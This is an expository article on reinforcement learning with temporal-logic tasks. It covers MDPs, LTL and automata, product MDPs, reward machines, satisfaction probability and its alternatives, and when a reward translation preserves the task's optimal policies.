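# When a Reward Function Is Faithful to a Task: Optimality Preservation in Reinforcement Learning

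## What are a task, a reward and an optimal policy in this setting?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical reward. The agent's designer usually cares less about the reward than about a task, such as getting a robot to its charging dock or keeping a car out of a closed road. Someone has to turn the task into rewards, and the behaviour that earns the most reward may then fail the task. Some researchers make this problem exact by writing the task in a formal logic and asking whether the reward is *faithful* to it, meaning that every optimal way of earning the reward is also an optimal way of doing the task, whatever the probabilities that govern the environment. Whether a faithful reward exists depends on how one adds up the rewards and on whether they may depend on the past.

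### Environments, policies and runs

The usual model of an environment is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Alur, Bansal and colleagues, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as (S, A, s₀, P). S contains the environment's states and A the agent's possible actions, and both sets are finite. The agent starts in state s₀, and P gives the transition probabilities. P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s, so for each s and a these probabilities sum to 1 over all s′. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

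*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses an MDP with two states, a road and a petrol station. The agent starts on the road, where it can *wait*, which leaves it there, or *drive*, which takes it to the station. At the station it can only drive, which takes it back to the road. Every transition has probability 1.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it takes the history so far, a finite sequence s₀a₀s₁a₁…sₜ, and returns a probability for each action. A policy is *memoryless* if these probabilities depend only on the last state of the history. "Always drive" is memoryless, but "drive to the station and back, then wait for ever" is not, because it prescribes different actions on the road at different times.

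An agent that follows a policy produces a *run*, an infinite sequence of states and actions. The probability that a run begins with s₀a₀s₁…sₜ is the product, over its steps, of P(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) and the probability that the policy picks aᵢ after the history up to that point. These probabilities uniquely determine the probability of events that concern the whole infinite run, such as "the agent visits the station infinitely often".

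### Two ways of adding up rewards

A *reward function* R assigns a number to each transition. The reward at step i is rᵢ = R(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁). A run yields an infinite sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and we have to choose how to reduce it to a single number.

The *discounted reward* of a policy π uses a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1:

Disc(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … ]

Here E is the expected value over the runs that π produces. The shrinking weights keep the sum finite. If no reward is larger than 1, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ).

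The *limit-average reward* is the long-run reward per step:

Avg(π) = lim inf, as t → ∞, of E[ (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t ]

Discounted reward and limit average can rank policies very differently. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each arrival at the petrol station and 0 otherwise. Always driving yields the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which give a discounted reward of about 5.26 with γ = 0.9 and a limit average of 1/2. If the agent instead waits for a hundred steps before it starts driving, its discounted reward falls to about 0.00014, but its limit average is still 1/2. This happens because discounting puts nearly all the weight on the early steps, while the limit average ignores any finite beginning.

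The formula uses a "lim inf" because the running average of the rewards may never converge. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step only when it waits, and it waits for 1 step, drives for 2, waits for 4, drives for 8, and so on. Its running average keeps swinging between values near 1/3 and values near 2/3, and the lim inf is the lower of these, 1/3. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) use the upper value instead in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The best achievable value is the same either way in a finite MDP with bounded rewards because, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, such an MDP always has a memoryless optimal policy whose average converges.

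A policy is *optimal* for a reward if no policy has a higher value, and *ε-optimal* if its value is within ε of the best possible. For both discounted and limit-average reward, some memoryless policy is optimal, but other policies may be optimal too. With a reward for each arrival at the station, always driving maximises the limit average, and so does waiting a hundred steps and then always driving. Such ties matter because faithfulness concerns every optimal policy.

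### Tasks as sets of runs

To state a task, the designer first picks a few *propositions*, which are yes-or-no facts such as "at the goal", and a *labelling function*, which labels each point of a run with the propositions that are true there. Each run then produces a sequence of labels, and a task is a set of acceptable label sequences. Alur and colleagues attach the labels to states, but Le and colleagues attach them to transitions, which is slightly more general because a task can then mention actions ("reach the top floor without ever taking the lift"). The petrol-station world has a single proposition, p, which is true only on the drive from the road to the station.

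*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, is a language for describing such sets. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking the behaviour of computer systems. It extends the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with operators about time: X φ (φ holds at the next step), F φ (φ holds eventually), G φ (φ holds always) and ψ U φ (φ holds at some point, and ψ holds at every step until then). Four simple patterns cover many tasks. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) provides familiar test problems for three of them.

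- **Reach a goal**: F goal. One visit is enough, at any time. In the Mountain-Car problem, a car has to get to the top of a hill.
- **Stay safe**: G safe. A single unsafe step spoils the run for good. In Cart-Pole, a pole on a moving cart has to stay upright.
- **Visit a place infinitely often**: G F place. At every moment another visit still lies ahead, as for a robot on patrol. The gaps between visits may be as long as one likes.
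- **Eventually stay in a place**: F G place. From some moment on the agent never leaves, and what it did before then is irrelevant. In Pendulum-Swing-Up, a pendulum has to end up balanced and remain so.

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, 2023) gives the full recursive definition of what a formula means. Let w = w₀w₁w₂… be a sequence of labels, where each label is the set of propositions true at that step. Then w satisfies a proposition b if b is in w₀. It satisfies X φ if the sequence from position 1 onward satisfies φ. It satisfies ψ U φ if, for some i, the sequence from position i onward satisfies φ and the sequence from every earlier position onward satisfies ψ. The other two operators are abbreviations, with F φ standing for "true U φ" and G φ for "not F not φ".

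Formulas combine freely. "Visit the petrol station exactly once" becomes

(¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p)

or, in words, no visit until a visit after which there is never another.

A run either satisfies a formula or fails it, so the value of a policy for a task is its *satisfaction probability*, the probability that its run satisfies the task. An optimal policy maximises this probability, and it may need memory to do so. In the petrol-station world, a memoryless policy is determined by one number, the probability x of driving when the agent is on the road. The agent never visits the station if x is 0, and visits it infinitely often with probability 1 if x is above 0. Every memoryless policy therefore has satisfaction probability 0, while a policy that drives to the station and back and then waits for ever has satisfaction probability 1.

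### How an automaton checks a run

A formula is a statement about a whole infinite run, but a learner needs something it can update step by step, such as an *automaton*. An automaton has finitely many states, a starting state, and a table that gives the next state from the current state and the latest label. For the petrol-station task, three states are enough: q₀ (no visit yet), q₁ (one visit) and q₂ (two or more). Each p moves the automaton to the next state until it reaches q₂, where it stays. An empty label leaves the state unchanged.

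The run never ends, so acceptance cannot depend on a final state. Under the *Büchi condition*, the designer marks some states as accepting, and the automaton accepts a run if the run puts it in an accepting state infinitely often. (Kazemi and colleagues mark transitions instead of states, but the idea is the same.) With q₁ as the accepting state, the automaton accepts exactly the runs in which the agent visits the station once. It stays in q₀ if the agent never visits, ends up in q₁ forever if the agent visits exactly once, and ends up in q₂ forever if the agent visits more than once.

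A task is *ω-regular* if some automaton with a Büchi condition accepts exactly the task's acceptable label sequences. The automaton may have a choice of next states, and ω refers to the sequences' infinite length. Every LTL formula defines an ω-regular task, but LTL cannot express some ω-regular tasks, such as "p holds at every second step, and may or may not hold in between".

The automaton for the petrol station is deterministic, meaning it never has a choice of next state. Deterministic automata with a Büchi condition cannot express every ω-regular task, and the standard counterexample is "eventually stay in a place". Deterministic automata can express these tasks with a *Rabin condition*, which lists pairs of sets of states (A, R) and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, some state in A recurs forever and every state in R eventually stops appearing. A *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton*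 keeps the Büchi condition but can choose when to jump into a second part, where everything is deterministic. For "eventually stay in a place", the jump is a guess that the agent will never leave again, and the guess is wrong if the agent leaves even once. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) uses limit-deterministic automata, partly because a Rabin automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the formula it is translated from.

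### The product of environment and automaton

The *product MDP* combines the environment and the automaton. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the environment and q is a state of the automaton. When the agent takes action a in s and lands in s′, the automaton reads the label of that transition and moves from q to q′. Because the automaton is deterministic, the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under a is P(s, a, s′).

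In the petrol station example, the construction starts at the pair (road, q₀). Waiting produces no p, so the pair stays the same. Driving produces a p and leads to (station, q₁). The only action there is to drive back, which produces no p and leads to (road, q₁). Continuing this way gives five pairs.

| Product state | After *wait* | After *drive* |
|---|---|---|
| (road, q₀) | (road, q₀) | (station, q₁) |
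| (station, q₁) | not available | (road, q₁) |
| (road, q₁) | (road, q₁) | (station, q₂) |
| (station, q₂) | not available | (road, q₂) |
| (road, q₂) | (road, q₂) | (station, q₂) |

The sixth conceivable pair, (station, q₀), never occurs, since arriving at the station moves the automaton out of q₀.

The road is now three separate states, so the policy doesn't need memory. A policy that drives at (road, q₀) and waits at (road, q₁) is memoryless on the product and does the task with probability 1. In general, for a deterministic automaton or a suitable limit-deterministic one, some memoryless policy on the product is optimal for the task, and it translates back into a policy with finite memory in the original environment.

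What a policy can do for ever depends on the *end components* of the product. An end component is a set of states, with a choice of one or more permitted actions at each, that meets two conditions. No permitted action ever leads out of the set, and the agent can get from any state in the set to any other by permitted actions. The petrol-station product has five of them:

- (road, q₀) with waiting
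- (road, q₁) with waiting
- (road, q₂) with waiting
- (road, q₂) and (station, q₂) with driving at both
- the same two states with driving at both and waiting also permitted on the road

The list in the paper by Le and colleagues mistakenly leaves (station, q₂) out of the last two, although driving from the road leads there. The pair (station, q₁) belongs to no end component because the agent passes through it at most once.

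An end component is *accepting* if the automaton would accept a run that kept visiting all of the component's states. Under a Büchi condition, this means the component contains an accepting state. Here the only accepting end component is the state (road, q₁) with the action of waiting, which corresponds to the plan of visiting once and then staying away.

Luca de Alfaro proved that, under any policy, the states and actions that recur forever form an end component with probability 1. Conversely, once the agent is inside an end component, some policy keeps it there and visits every state and action in it infinitely often. A question about infinite behaviour therefore becomes one about reachability, since the best achievable satisfaction probability equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

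An agent can reach an accepting end component, stay inside it for ever and still fail the task. Le and colleagues give the example of a two-state world in which the agent should visit the second state infinitely often but can also loop at the first. The two states together form an accepting end component, so an agent that loops at the first state for ever stays inside the component but fails the task. Hahn and colleagues rule this out with a stricter definition, under which an end component is accepting only if every run that settles in it is accepted.

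### What the learner knows

If P were known, one could compute all of this and find an optimal policy. In reinforcement learning, the learner does not know P, but it knows the states, the actions, the starting state, the labels and the task, and hence the automaton. Alur and colleagues describe its access to the environment as a simulator with two functions. *Reset* puts the agent back in s₀. *Step(a)* carries out action a and returns a next state drawn at random according to P. The simulator may be the physical robot itself. Yang and colleagues also consider a learner with greater access, which can request a sample from any state and action without having to travel there first. In both cases the learner can estimate the probabilities from samples but cannot observe them directly. Hau and Abate still pose the problem this way in 2026, with an unknown MDP, a given LTL formula, and the goal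 of maximising the probability of satisfying it.

The learner can move through the product without knowing P by taking a step, looking up the label and updating the automaton state. However, it cannot list the end components in advance, because they depend on which transitions have nonzero probability. The size of a nonzero probability does not affect them, so lowering a transition's probability from 0.5 to 0.01 preserves every end component. Lowering it to 0 may remove some and create new ones.

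### Reward machines

An ordinary reward function depends only on the current transition, so it assigns the same reward to the first visit to the petrol station and to the fifth. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) describes a reward function with a finite internal state, called a *reward machine*, which can reward the two visits differently. In the paper's simplest example, an agent has to deliver coffee to an office. The machine starts in a state where nothing earns a reward. When the agent picks up the coffee, the machine moves to a second state, where reaching the office earns a reward.

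Le and colleagues define a reward machine as a tuple (U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ), where U is a finite set of machine states and u₀ is the initial state. After a transition (s, a, s′), the update function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the transition and returns the next machine state. The function δᵣ takes the same inputs and returns the reward. A machine with a single state is an ordinary reward function.

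For the petrol station, we use three machine states, u₀, u₁ and u₂, which count visits as the automaton does. The reward is 1 for every step that begins in u₁ and 0 for every other step. A run with exactly one visit then has a limit average of 1, and any other run has a limit average of 0. The limit-average reward of any policy therefore equals its satisfaction probability, so the same policies maximize both. Le and colleagues prove that no memoryless reward function with limit averages has the right optimal policies in this world, so the memory is necessary.

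A reward machine may look like a departure from standard reinforcement learning, but running it beside the environment brings back the standard case. The construction is the one used for the automaton. The states of the enlarged MDP are pairs (s, u). A move from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a has probability P(s, a, s′) if u′ is the machine's next state, and 0 otherwise. Its reward is

R′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δᵣ(u, (s, a, s′))

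This is an ordinary reward function, since it depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair. A policy on the pairs earns exactly what the corresponding policy earns from the reward machine in the original environment. Toro Icarte and colleagues state this for discounted reward, and Alur and colleagues for limit averages as well. The learner doesn't need to know P, because it can call the original simulator, update u and look up the reward. It can then apply a standard learning algorithm to the pairs unchanged.

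Adding a reward machine can enlarge the state space from |S| states to as many as |S| × |U|. The machine's memory is also finite, so its rewards cannot depend on an exact count of visits that may grow without bound.

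## Why is a task scored by the probability of satisfying it?

The same policy can produce some runs that satisfy the task and others that fail it. For example, a robot heading for its charging dock may slip on one run and arrive on the next. To rank policies, the designer has to turn this mixture of successes and failures into one number.

The satisfaction probability is such a number. It is the expected value of a score that gives a run 1 if it satisfies the task φ and 0 if it does not:

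E[ 1(run satisfies φ) ] = 1 · Pr(run satisfies φ) + 0 · Pr(run fails φ) = Pr(run satisfies φ)

Mathematicians call the function 1(…) an *indicator*. Yang and colleagues treat both the indicator and the discounted reward as functions that assign a number to every infinite run, and the value of a policy is the expected number. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses satisfaction probability to train agents on many LTL tasks at once, and so does *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well such agents generalise.

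### Probabilities of infinite runs

We have to find the satisfaction probability from the probabilities of finite histories. We can't add up the probabilities of the acceptable runs, because a single infinite run usually has probability 0, as any particular infinite sequence of fair coin flips does. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) uses *cylinders*. The cylinder of a finite history is the set of all infinite runs that begin with it, and it has the same probability as the history. Every set built from cylinders by complements and countable unions then has a probability too.

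Suppose a robot tries to dock at every step and succeeds with probability 0.1 each time. The runs that first dock at attempt n have probability 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ · 0.1. These sets of runs don't overlap, and their union is "eventually dock", so its probability is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. "Never dock" is the complement and has probability 0. "Dock infinitely often" is the intersection, over all n, of the events "dock at some point after step n". Every ω-regular task can be built from events decided in finitely many steps, using complements, countable unions and countable intersections, so it has a satisfaction probability under every policy.

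The robot docks *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1, even though a run in which every attempt fails is conceivable. Finding a policy that satisfies the task almost surely is a different problem from maximising the probability of satisfying it. Hahn and colleagues point out that early work on learning ω-regular tasks, by Sadigh and others, aimed only at the almost-sure version. The two problems have the same solutions if some policy succeeds almost surely. But if there is a 5% chance that the battery dies before the robot can reach any dock, no policy succeeds almost surely, and we still want to distinguish a policy that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 60%.

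The distinction disappears for some of the *absolute liveness* tasks that Kazemi and colleagues study. In these tasks, a satisfying run still satisfies the task after any finite beginning is added to it. "Visit the dock infinitely often" is an absolute liveness task, but "visit the petrol station exactly once" is not, because the added beginning could include an extra visit. If the agent can also get from every state of the environment to every other, the highest achievable probability of satisfying an absolute liveness task is either 0 or 1. This is because, whenever success is possible, the product contains an end component in which the agent succeeds, and the agent can reach it with probability 1.

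### One reward at the end of an episode

A task is easy to turn into a reward if each episode has a fixed maximum length and success or failure is determined by the end. The designer gives a reward of 1 at the end for success, 0 for failure, and no other reward, so the expected total reward equals the probability of satisfying the task.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove this for games in which several agents act at once and each has its own task, written in a version of LTL for finite runs. In one of their games, an intruder has to break through without a collision before the episode ends. An automaton for each agent reads the labels during the episode, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its automaton ends in an accepting state. The agent's expected reward therefore equals its probability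 of satisfying its task, whatever strategies the others follow. Some requirements instead set an upper limit, such as "this should happen in at most 10% of episodes". The agent then gets 1 when the event does not happen, so its expected reward is 1 minus the probability of the event.

The equality requires an undiscounted reward. If every episode ends at the same step, discounting only multiplies all the values by the same constant, but if episodes can end early, discounting favours early success and can rank a less reliable policy higher. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always succeeds at step 10 earns 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, while one that succeeds at step 2 half the time and otherwise fails earns 0.5 · 0.9² ≈ 0.41.

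Most tasks on infinite runs have no last step at which to give a reward. Yang and colleagues identify these tasks using Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli's classification of formulas. A formula is *finitary* if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is satisfied. For other formulas, success, failure or both may be impossible to confirm in any finite number of steps.

| Task | Can a finite beginning guarantee success? | Can it guarantee failure? |
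|---|---|---|
| p holds for the first two steps | yes | yes |
| F goal | yes | no |
| G safe | no | yes |
| G F place | no | no |
| F G place | no | no |

After a million steps, an agent that has not reached the goal may still reach it, and one that has been safe may still crash. The formula alone does not rule out either outcome, though a particular environment can, for instance by trapping the agent. Cutting runs off after a fixed number of steps would create a last step, but it would also change what formulas mean. On a finite run, as Alur and colleagues note, "infinitely often p" and "eventually always p" both mean that p is true at the last step.

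### The case for counting only success

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of what can go wrong when a reward is tuned by hand until the agent behaves well, without a task specification. An agent should reach a goal without entering a bad state, and it has two actions. The first takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second takes it straight to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent enters a bad state and stays there forever. The first action satisfies the task with probability 0 and the second with probability 1 − p, so the second is better for every p below 1.

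Now suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. Being stuck for ever costs 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times as much as passing through once. The second action earns more only if

r · (1 − 5p) > 0.8 · p

With p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 works. With p = 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty makes the agent choose the right action. Raising the penalty makes things worse, because it increases the total penalty for getting stuck. This happens because the reward counts steps in bad states, while the task depends only on whether there are any. Littman and colleagues observe that a reward with memory avoids the problem by penalizing only the first bad state. The example is therefore evidence against rewards without memory, and it also shows why one would want to state the goal in a way that doesn't need retuning whenever p changes.

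Hahn and colleagues make a similar point about frequency. Suppose one policy is certain to make the automaton accept every ten steps, while another has a 0.5 probability of making it accept at every step and a 0.5 probability of never making it accept. If each acceptance earned a reward of 1, the expected limit averages would be 0.1 and 0.5, so the second policy would score five times as high. The satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0.5. Hahn and colleagues call the first policy better, which seems right for a task like "keep patrolling for ever". I would expect a courier company that wants as many deliveries as possible and can accept the risk to prefer the second.

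### What the measure leaves out

Satisfaction probability is a problem for the courier company because it ignores how frequently the agent succeeds, as long as it keeps succeeding. It also ignores speed. For F goal, arriving after three steps counts the same as arriving after three million. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) argue in *DeepLTL* that designers often prefer a faster policy even if it is slightly less likely to succeed.

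The satisfaction probability also does not measure margin. A car that passes one centimetre from a wall satisfies "never touch the wall" as fully as one that passes two metres away. All failures count as 0, however serious they are. If one policy fails 5% of the time by brushing a kerb, and another fails 4% of the time by hitting a pedestrian, the second has the higher probability of satisfying "never hit anything". Once a run has broken a safety rule, nothing the agent does later can change its score, so the measure gives the agent no reason to limit the damage.

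The problem is worse when failure is unavoidable in the long run. Suppose every action, in every state, carries at least a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. Then "never crash" has probability 0 under every policy. A careful driver and a reckless one are both optimal, and any reward is trivially faithful to the task in that environment, because no policy is worse than another at satisfying it.

### Scores that measure margin

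Some alternatives replace the 0-or-1 verdict with a signed margin called *robustness*. In *signal temporal logic*, a relative of LTL for numerical signals, each basic condition has a number that is positive when the condition holds. For "stay below 30 km/h", that number might be 30 minus the current speed. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. A positive result means the run satisfies the formula, and the size of the result measures by how much.

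Scoring runs by their margin, or robustness, can help a learner. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compared learning to maximise satisfaction probability with learning to maximise expected robustness in two simulations of robot navigation. Learning with robustness gave better results on both measures. A plausible reason is that a margin distinguishes a near miss from a run that fails badly, while the indicator gives 0 to both. But these simulation results don't imply that the two measures have the same optimal policies, and in general they don't.

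Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far apart they can be. A temporal behaviour tree has signal temporal logic formulas at its leaves, and its inner nodes combine subtasks in sequence, in parallel or as fallbacks. Their reward for a run adds up to a score U, minus a constant that depends only on the starting state. U consists of the scaled and discounted final margin and a penalty for safety violations. It is never positive on a run that fails the task. If U* is the largest possible score, and is positive, then for every policy

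Pr(run satisfies the task) ≥ E[U] / U*

In a successful run, U is at most U*, and in a failed run it is at most 0, so E[U] is at most U* times the probability of success.

The bound can be very loose. Let U* be 10. A policy that always succeeds with a score of 1 has E[U] = 1, so the bound guarantees only a 10% chance of success when the true chance is 100%. Another policy scores 10 in 80% of runs and fails narrowly in the rest, with scores close to 0. Its E[U] is about 8, so a learner that maximises the score would choose it over the policy that never fails. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge that maximising the score need not maximise satisfaction probability when the environment is random. But in a deterministic environment with finitely many actions and a limited number of steps, every policy that maximises the expected reward succeeds almost surely, provided that almost every starting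 state allows a run with a positive score.

There are two ways to use margins without this trade-off. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets a minimum margin δ in advance and maximises the probability of reaching it, so the objective is again an indicator, with the margin included in the task. Cloete and colleagues keep the original satisfaction probability as the objective and use closeness to success only to guide training, in a form that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

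### Discounted and expiring operators

To account for time, Jackermeier and Abate give a reward of γᵗ whenever the automaton is in an accepting state at step t. For F goal, the automaton stays in its accepting state once the agent has arrived, so arriving after n steps gives a return of γⁿ/(1 − γ). Compare a policy that arrives in 2 steps with probability 0.9, and otherwise never arrives, with one that always arrives in 20 steps. The faster policy has the higher value only when γ is below about 0.994. The choice of γ thus sets how much reliability the designer will give up for speed, and Jackermeier and Abate accept that their solutions may not have the highest satisfaction probability.

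Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman introduced *discounted LTL*, which builds the preference into the logic. Each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1, and a formula gives each run a value between 0 and 1. If p first becomes true at step n, "eventually p" has value λⁿ. If p first fails at step n, "always p" has value 1 − λⁿ. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and a policy's score is the expected value of the formula. Agents therefore try to succeed early and fail late, and the careful driver scores higher than the reckless one even when both will eventually crash.

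These values are no longer probabilities, and they can reverse a ranking that most people would find obvious. With λ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 scores 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993 on "always safe". A policy that is safe forever with probability 0.99, and otherwise crashes on the first step, scores about 0.990, so it ranks below the policy that is certain to crash. Alur and colleagues also discuss the formula "always p, and eventually not p", which no run can satisfy in ordinary LTL. Under discounting with λ = 0.99, an agent that keeps p true for 69 steps and then makes it false gets a value of almost 0.5.

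The optimal policies can become more complicated too. Alur and colleagues describe an agent that leaves its first state after a random delay and must then decide how long to stay in the second state before moving to the third. Their formula uses two different discount factors, and the longer the initial delay, the longer the agent should stay in the second state. Since the delay has no upper limit, no finite memory is enough. If every operator has the same discount factor, finite memory is enough, and there is a reward machine whose discounted reward matches the formula's value. In exchange for the added complexity, tiny changes in the transition probabilities no longer cause large changes in the value, as they can for ordinary LTL.

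*Geometric LTL*, or GLTL, gets a similar effect by chance instead of by discounting. In the version that Littman and colleagues propose, each operator expires with probability 1 − μ at every step. "Always safe" means that the agent stays safe until the operator expires, and "eventually goal" means that it arrives before then. With μ = 0.9, the window lasts ten steps on average. The score is still a probability of success, but for a task with a random deadline. If the agent has a chance ε per step of leaving the safe state, the probability of satisfying "always safe" is roughly 0.1/(0.1 + ε). This is about 0.99 for ε = 0.001, whereas the ordinary probability is 0. In the example with two actions, GLTL gives the right answer for every slip probability below 1. (The paper names the wrong action at this point, against its own earlier argument.)

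For a single operator, GLTL and discounted LTL give nearly the same values, because the probability that a window is still open after n steps shrinks like μⁿ. They differ when a formula combines operators, and Alur and colleagues argue that GLTL has no clear meaning for nested operators. In both logics, events far enough in the future hardly count, so they suit a delivery robot better than a nuclear waste store.

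### Rewards that come second to the task

A designer can also keep satisfaction probability as the first measure and add a second one to choose among the policies that maximize it. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) does this by combining a reward machine with a Büchi automaton. In its main example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, and a loose electrical wire blocks the short way between two of them. The robot can go the long way round or try to fix the wire, which destroys the robot with probability 1/5. If the robot maximizes only a discounted reward for completed rounds, it tries to fix the wire, because the shorter rounds outweigh the risk. If it must first maximize the probability of patrolling for ever, and only then the reward, it takes the long way.

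There may be no best policy for such a pair of aims. Suppose an agent writes an a or a b at every step, earns 1 for each a and 0 for each b, and must write infinitely many b's. With discount factor λ, the reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − λ), and the agent earns that much only if it never writes a b. If it writes a's for N steps and b's from then on, it satisfies the task and earns (1 − λᴺ)/(1 − λ). Increasing N always increases the reward, which gets arbitrarily close to the limit but never reaches it. Hahn and colleagues therefore settle for policies that maximise satisfaction probability exactly and come within ε of the best reward.

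With the limit average, by contrast, an optimal policy exists in an example from Kazemi and colleagues, but it needs infinite memory. The agent has to visit one state infinitely often but earns its reward in another. If it stays with the reward for longer and longer stretches between visits, it still does the task and its limit average is 1, the highest possible. It needs infinite memory to keep lengthening the stretches. An agent that always uses the same stretch length k has a limit average of k/(k + 2), or 0.98 for k = 98.

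### Delay, damage and the choice of measure

A designer who dislikes delay can often keep scoring by satisfaction probability and add a deadline to the task. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is a finitary LTL formula. However, it counts arriving at step 100 as full success and arriving at step 101 as failure. A secondary reward for speed avoids this sharp cutoff, but because reliability takes strict priority, the agent will accept any delay for the smallest gain in reliability. A designer willing to trade a little reliability for a lot of speed should use a discounted score and choose the discount factor to match that trade.

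Damage is harder to account for. The designer can split "never hit anything" into "never hit a person" and "never hit a kerb" and give the first absolute priority, but then the best robot may well be one that never leaves its dock. A less rigid option is to require a probability of at least 0.999 of never hitting a person and choose freely among the policies that meet it, though this still treats all injuries alike. To go further, the designer needs a penalty for each kind of failure, and Littman and colleagues doubt that people can give sensible figures even for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. I think that is a fair warning about false precision, but when failures differ as much as hitting a kerb and hitting a pedestrian, rough penalties are better than a measure that scores both 0.

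## What must a reward preserve to count as faithful?

Every policy has two scores, its probability of satisfying the task and its discounted or limit-average reward. If a learner is to maximise the reward instead of the satisfaction probability, the two scores must agree in some respect, though not necessarily completely. Jothimurugan observes that researchers had proposed several translations from logical tasks to rewards without a formal notion of which translations are meaningful. The definition he and his co-authors propose requires little agreement between the scores, but requires it in every environment the agent might face.

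### Four levels of agreement

From strongest to weakest, the possible requirements are:

- **Equal values**: the reward value of every policy is its satisfaction probability.
- **Same ranking**: one policy earns at least as much reward as another exactly when it is at least as likely to satisfy the task.
- **Same optimal policies**: the policies that maximise the reward are exactly those that maximise the satisfaction probability.
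- **Inclusion**: every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability, but some policies that are optimal for the task may earn less reward.

A reward that meets one of these requirements also meets all the weaker ones. Equality of values is a demanding requirement, but Alur and colleagues meet it for two simple tasks with limit averages. For "reach the goal", a reward machine with two states gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step from then on. A run has a limit average of 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it does not, so a policy's value is its probability of success. For "stay safe", the machine gives a reward of 1 until the first unsafe step and 0 from then on.

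A reward can meet some of these requirements without meeting others. Suppose four policies, A, B, C and D, satisfy a task with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. A and B are optimal for the task. The table shows which requirements each of five rewards meets.

| Reward for A, B, C, D | Equal values | Same ranking | Same optimal policies | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 3, 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
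| 10, 10, 1, 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 10, 8, 1, 3 | no | no | no | yes |
| 10, 8, 9.99, 3 | no | no | no | yes |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | no | no | no | no |

With (10, 10, 1, 3), D earns more than C, even though C is more than twice as likely to succeed. This doesn't affect a learner that finds the optimum, because A and B still earn the most. With (10, 8, 1, 3), A also earns more than B, perhaps because the designer added a small bonus for speed. The learner then returns A, which is as good for the task as any policy.

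The constant reward fails even inclusion. Every policy that is optimal for the task is also optimal for this reward, but so are C and D. That overlap doesn't help the designer, because the learner may still return D.

In the table, A to D are the only policies. In an MDP, the agent can also pick one of them at random at the start and follow it, which makes the ranking much harder to preserve. For example, a mixture that picks A with probability 3/7 and D with probability 4/7 has a satisfaction probability of 0.5, the same as C's, but under the reward (10, 10, 3, 1) it earns about 4.86 while C earns 3. To rank all such mixtures correctly, a discounted reward must give every policy a value equal to a constant plus a fixed positive multiple of its satisfaction probability. Mixing doesn't make inclusion harder to preserve, because a mixture is optimal only if every policy in it is optimal.

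### Why inclusion is the definition

Alur and colleagues choose inclusion because the translation is meant to find a policy that is optimal for the task, and inclusion is enough for that. A designer who has policy A does not need a guarantee that B would have earned as much reward.

To state the definition, write Π_opt(M, φ) for the set of policies with the highest value in the MDP M, where φ may be a task or a reward. An *optimality-preserving specification translation* is a computable function that takes the states S, the actions A, the starting state s₀, the labelling function L and a specification φ, and returns a specification φ′. For every choice of transition probabilities P, with M = (S, A, s₀, P, L), it must be true that

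Π_opt(M, φ′) ⊆ Π_opt(M, φ)

Here φ is the task and φ′ is the reward, including any discount factor. "Computable" means that some algorithm produces the reward from the inputs.

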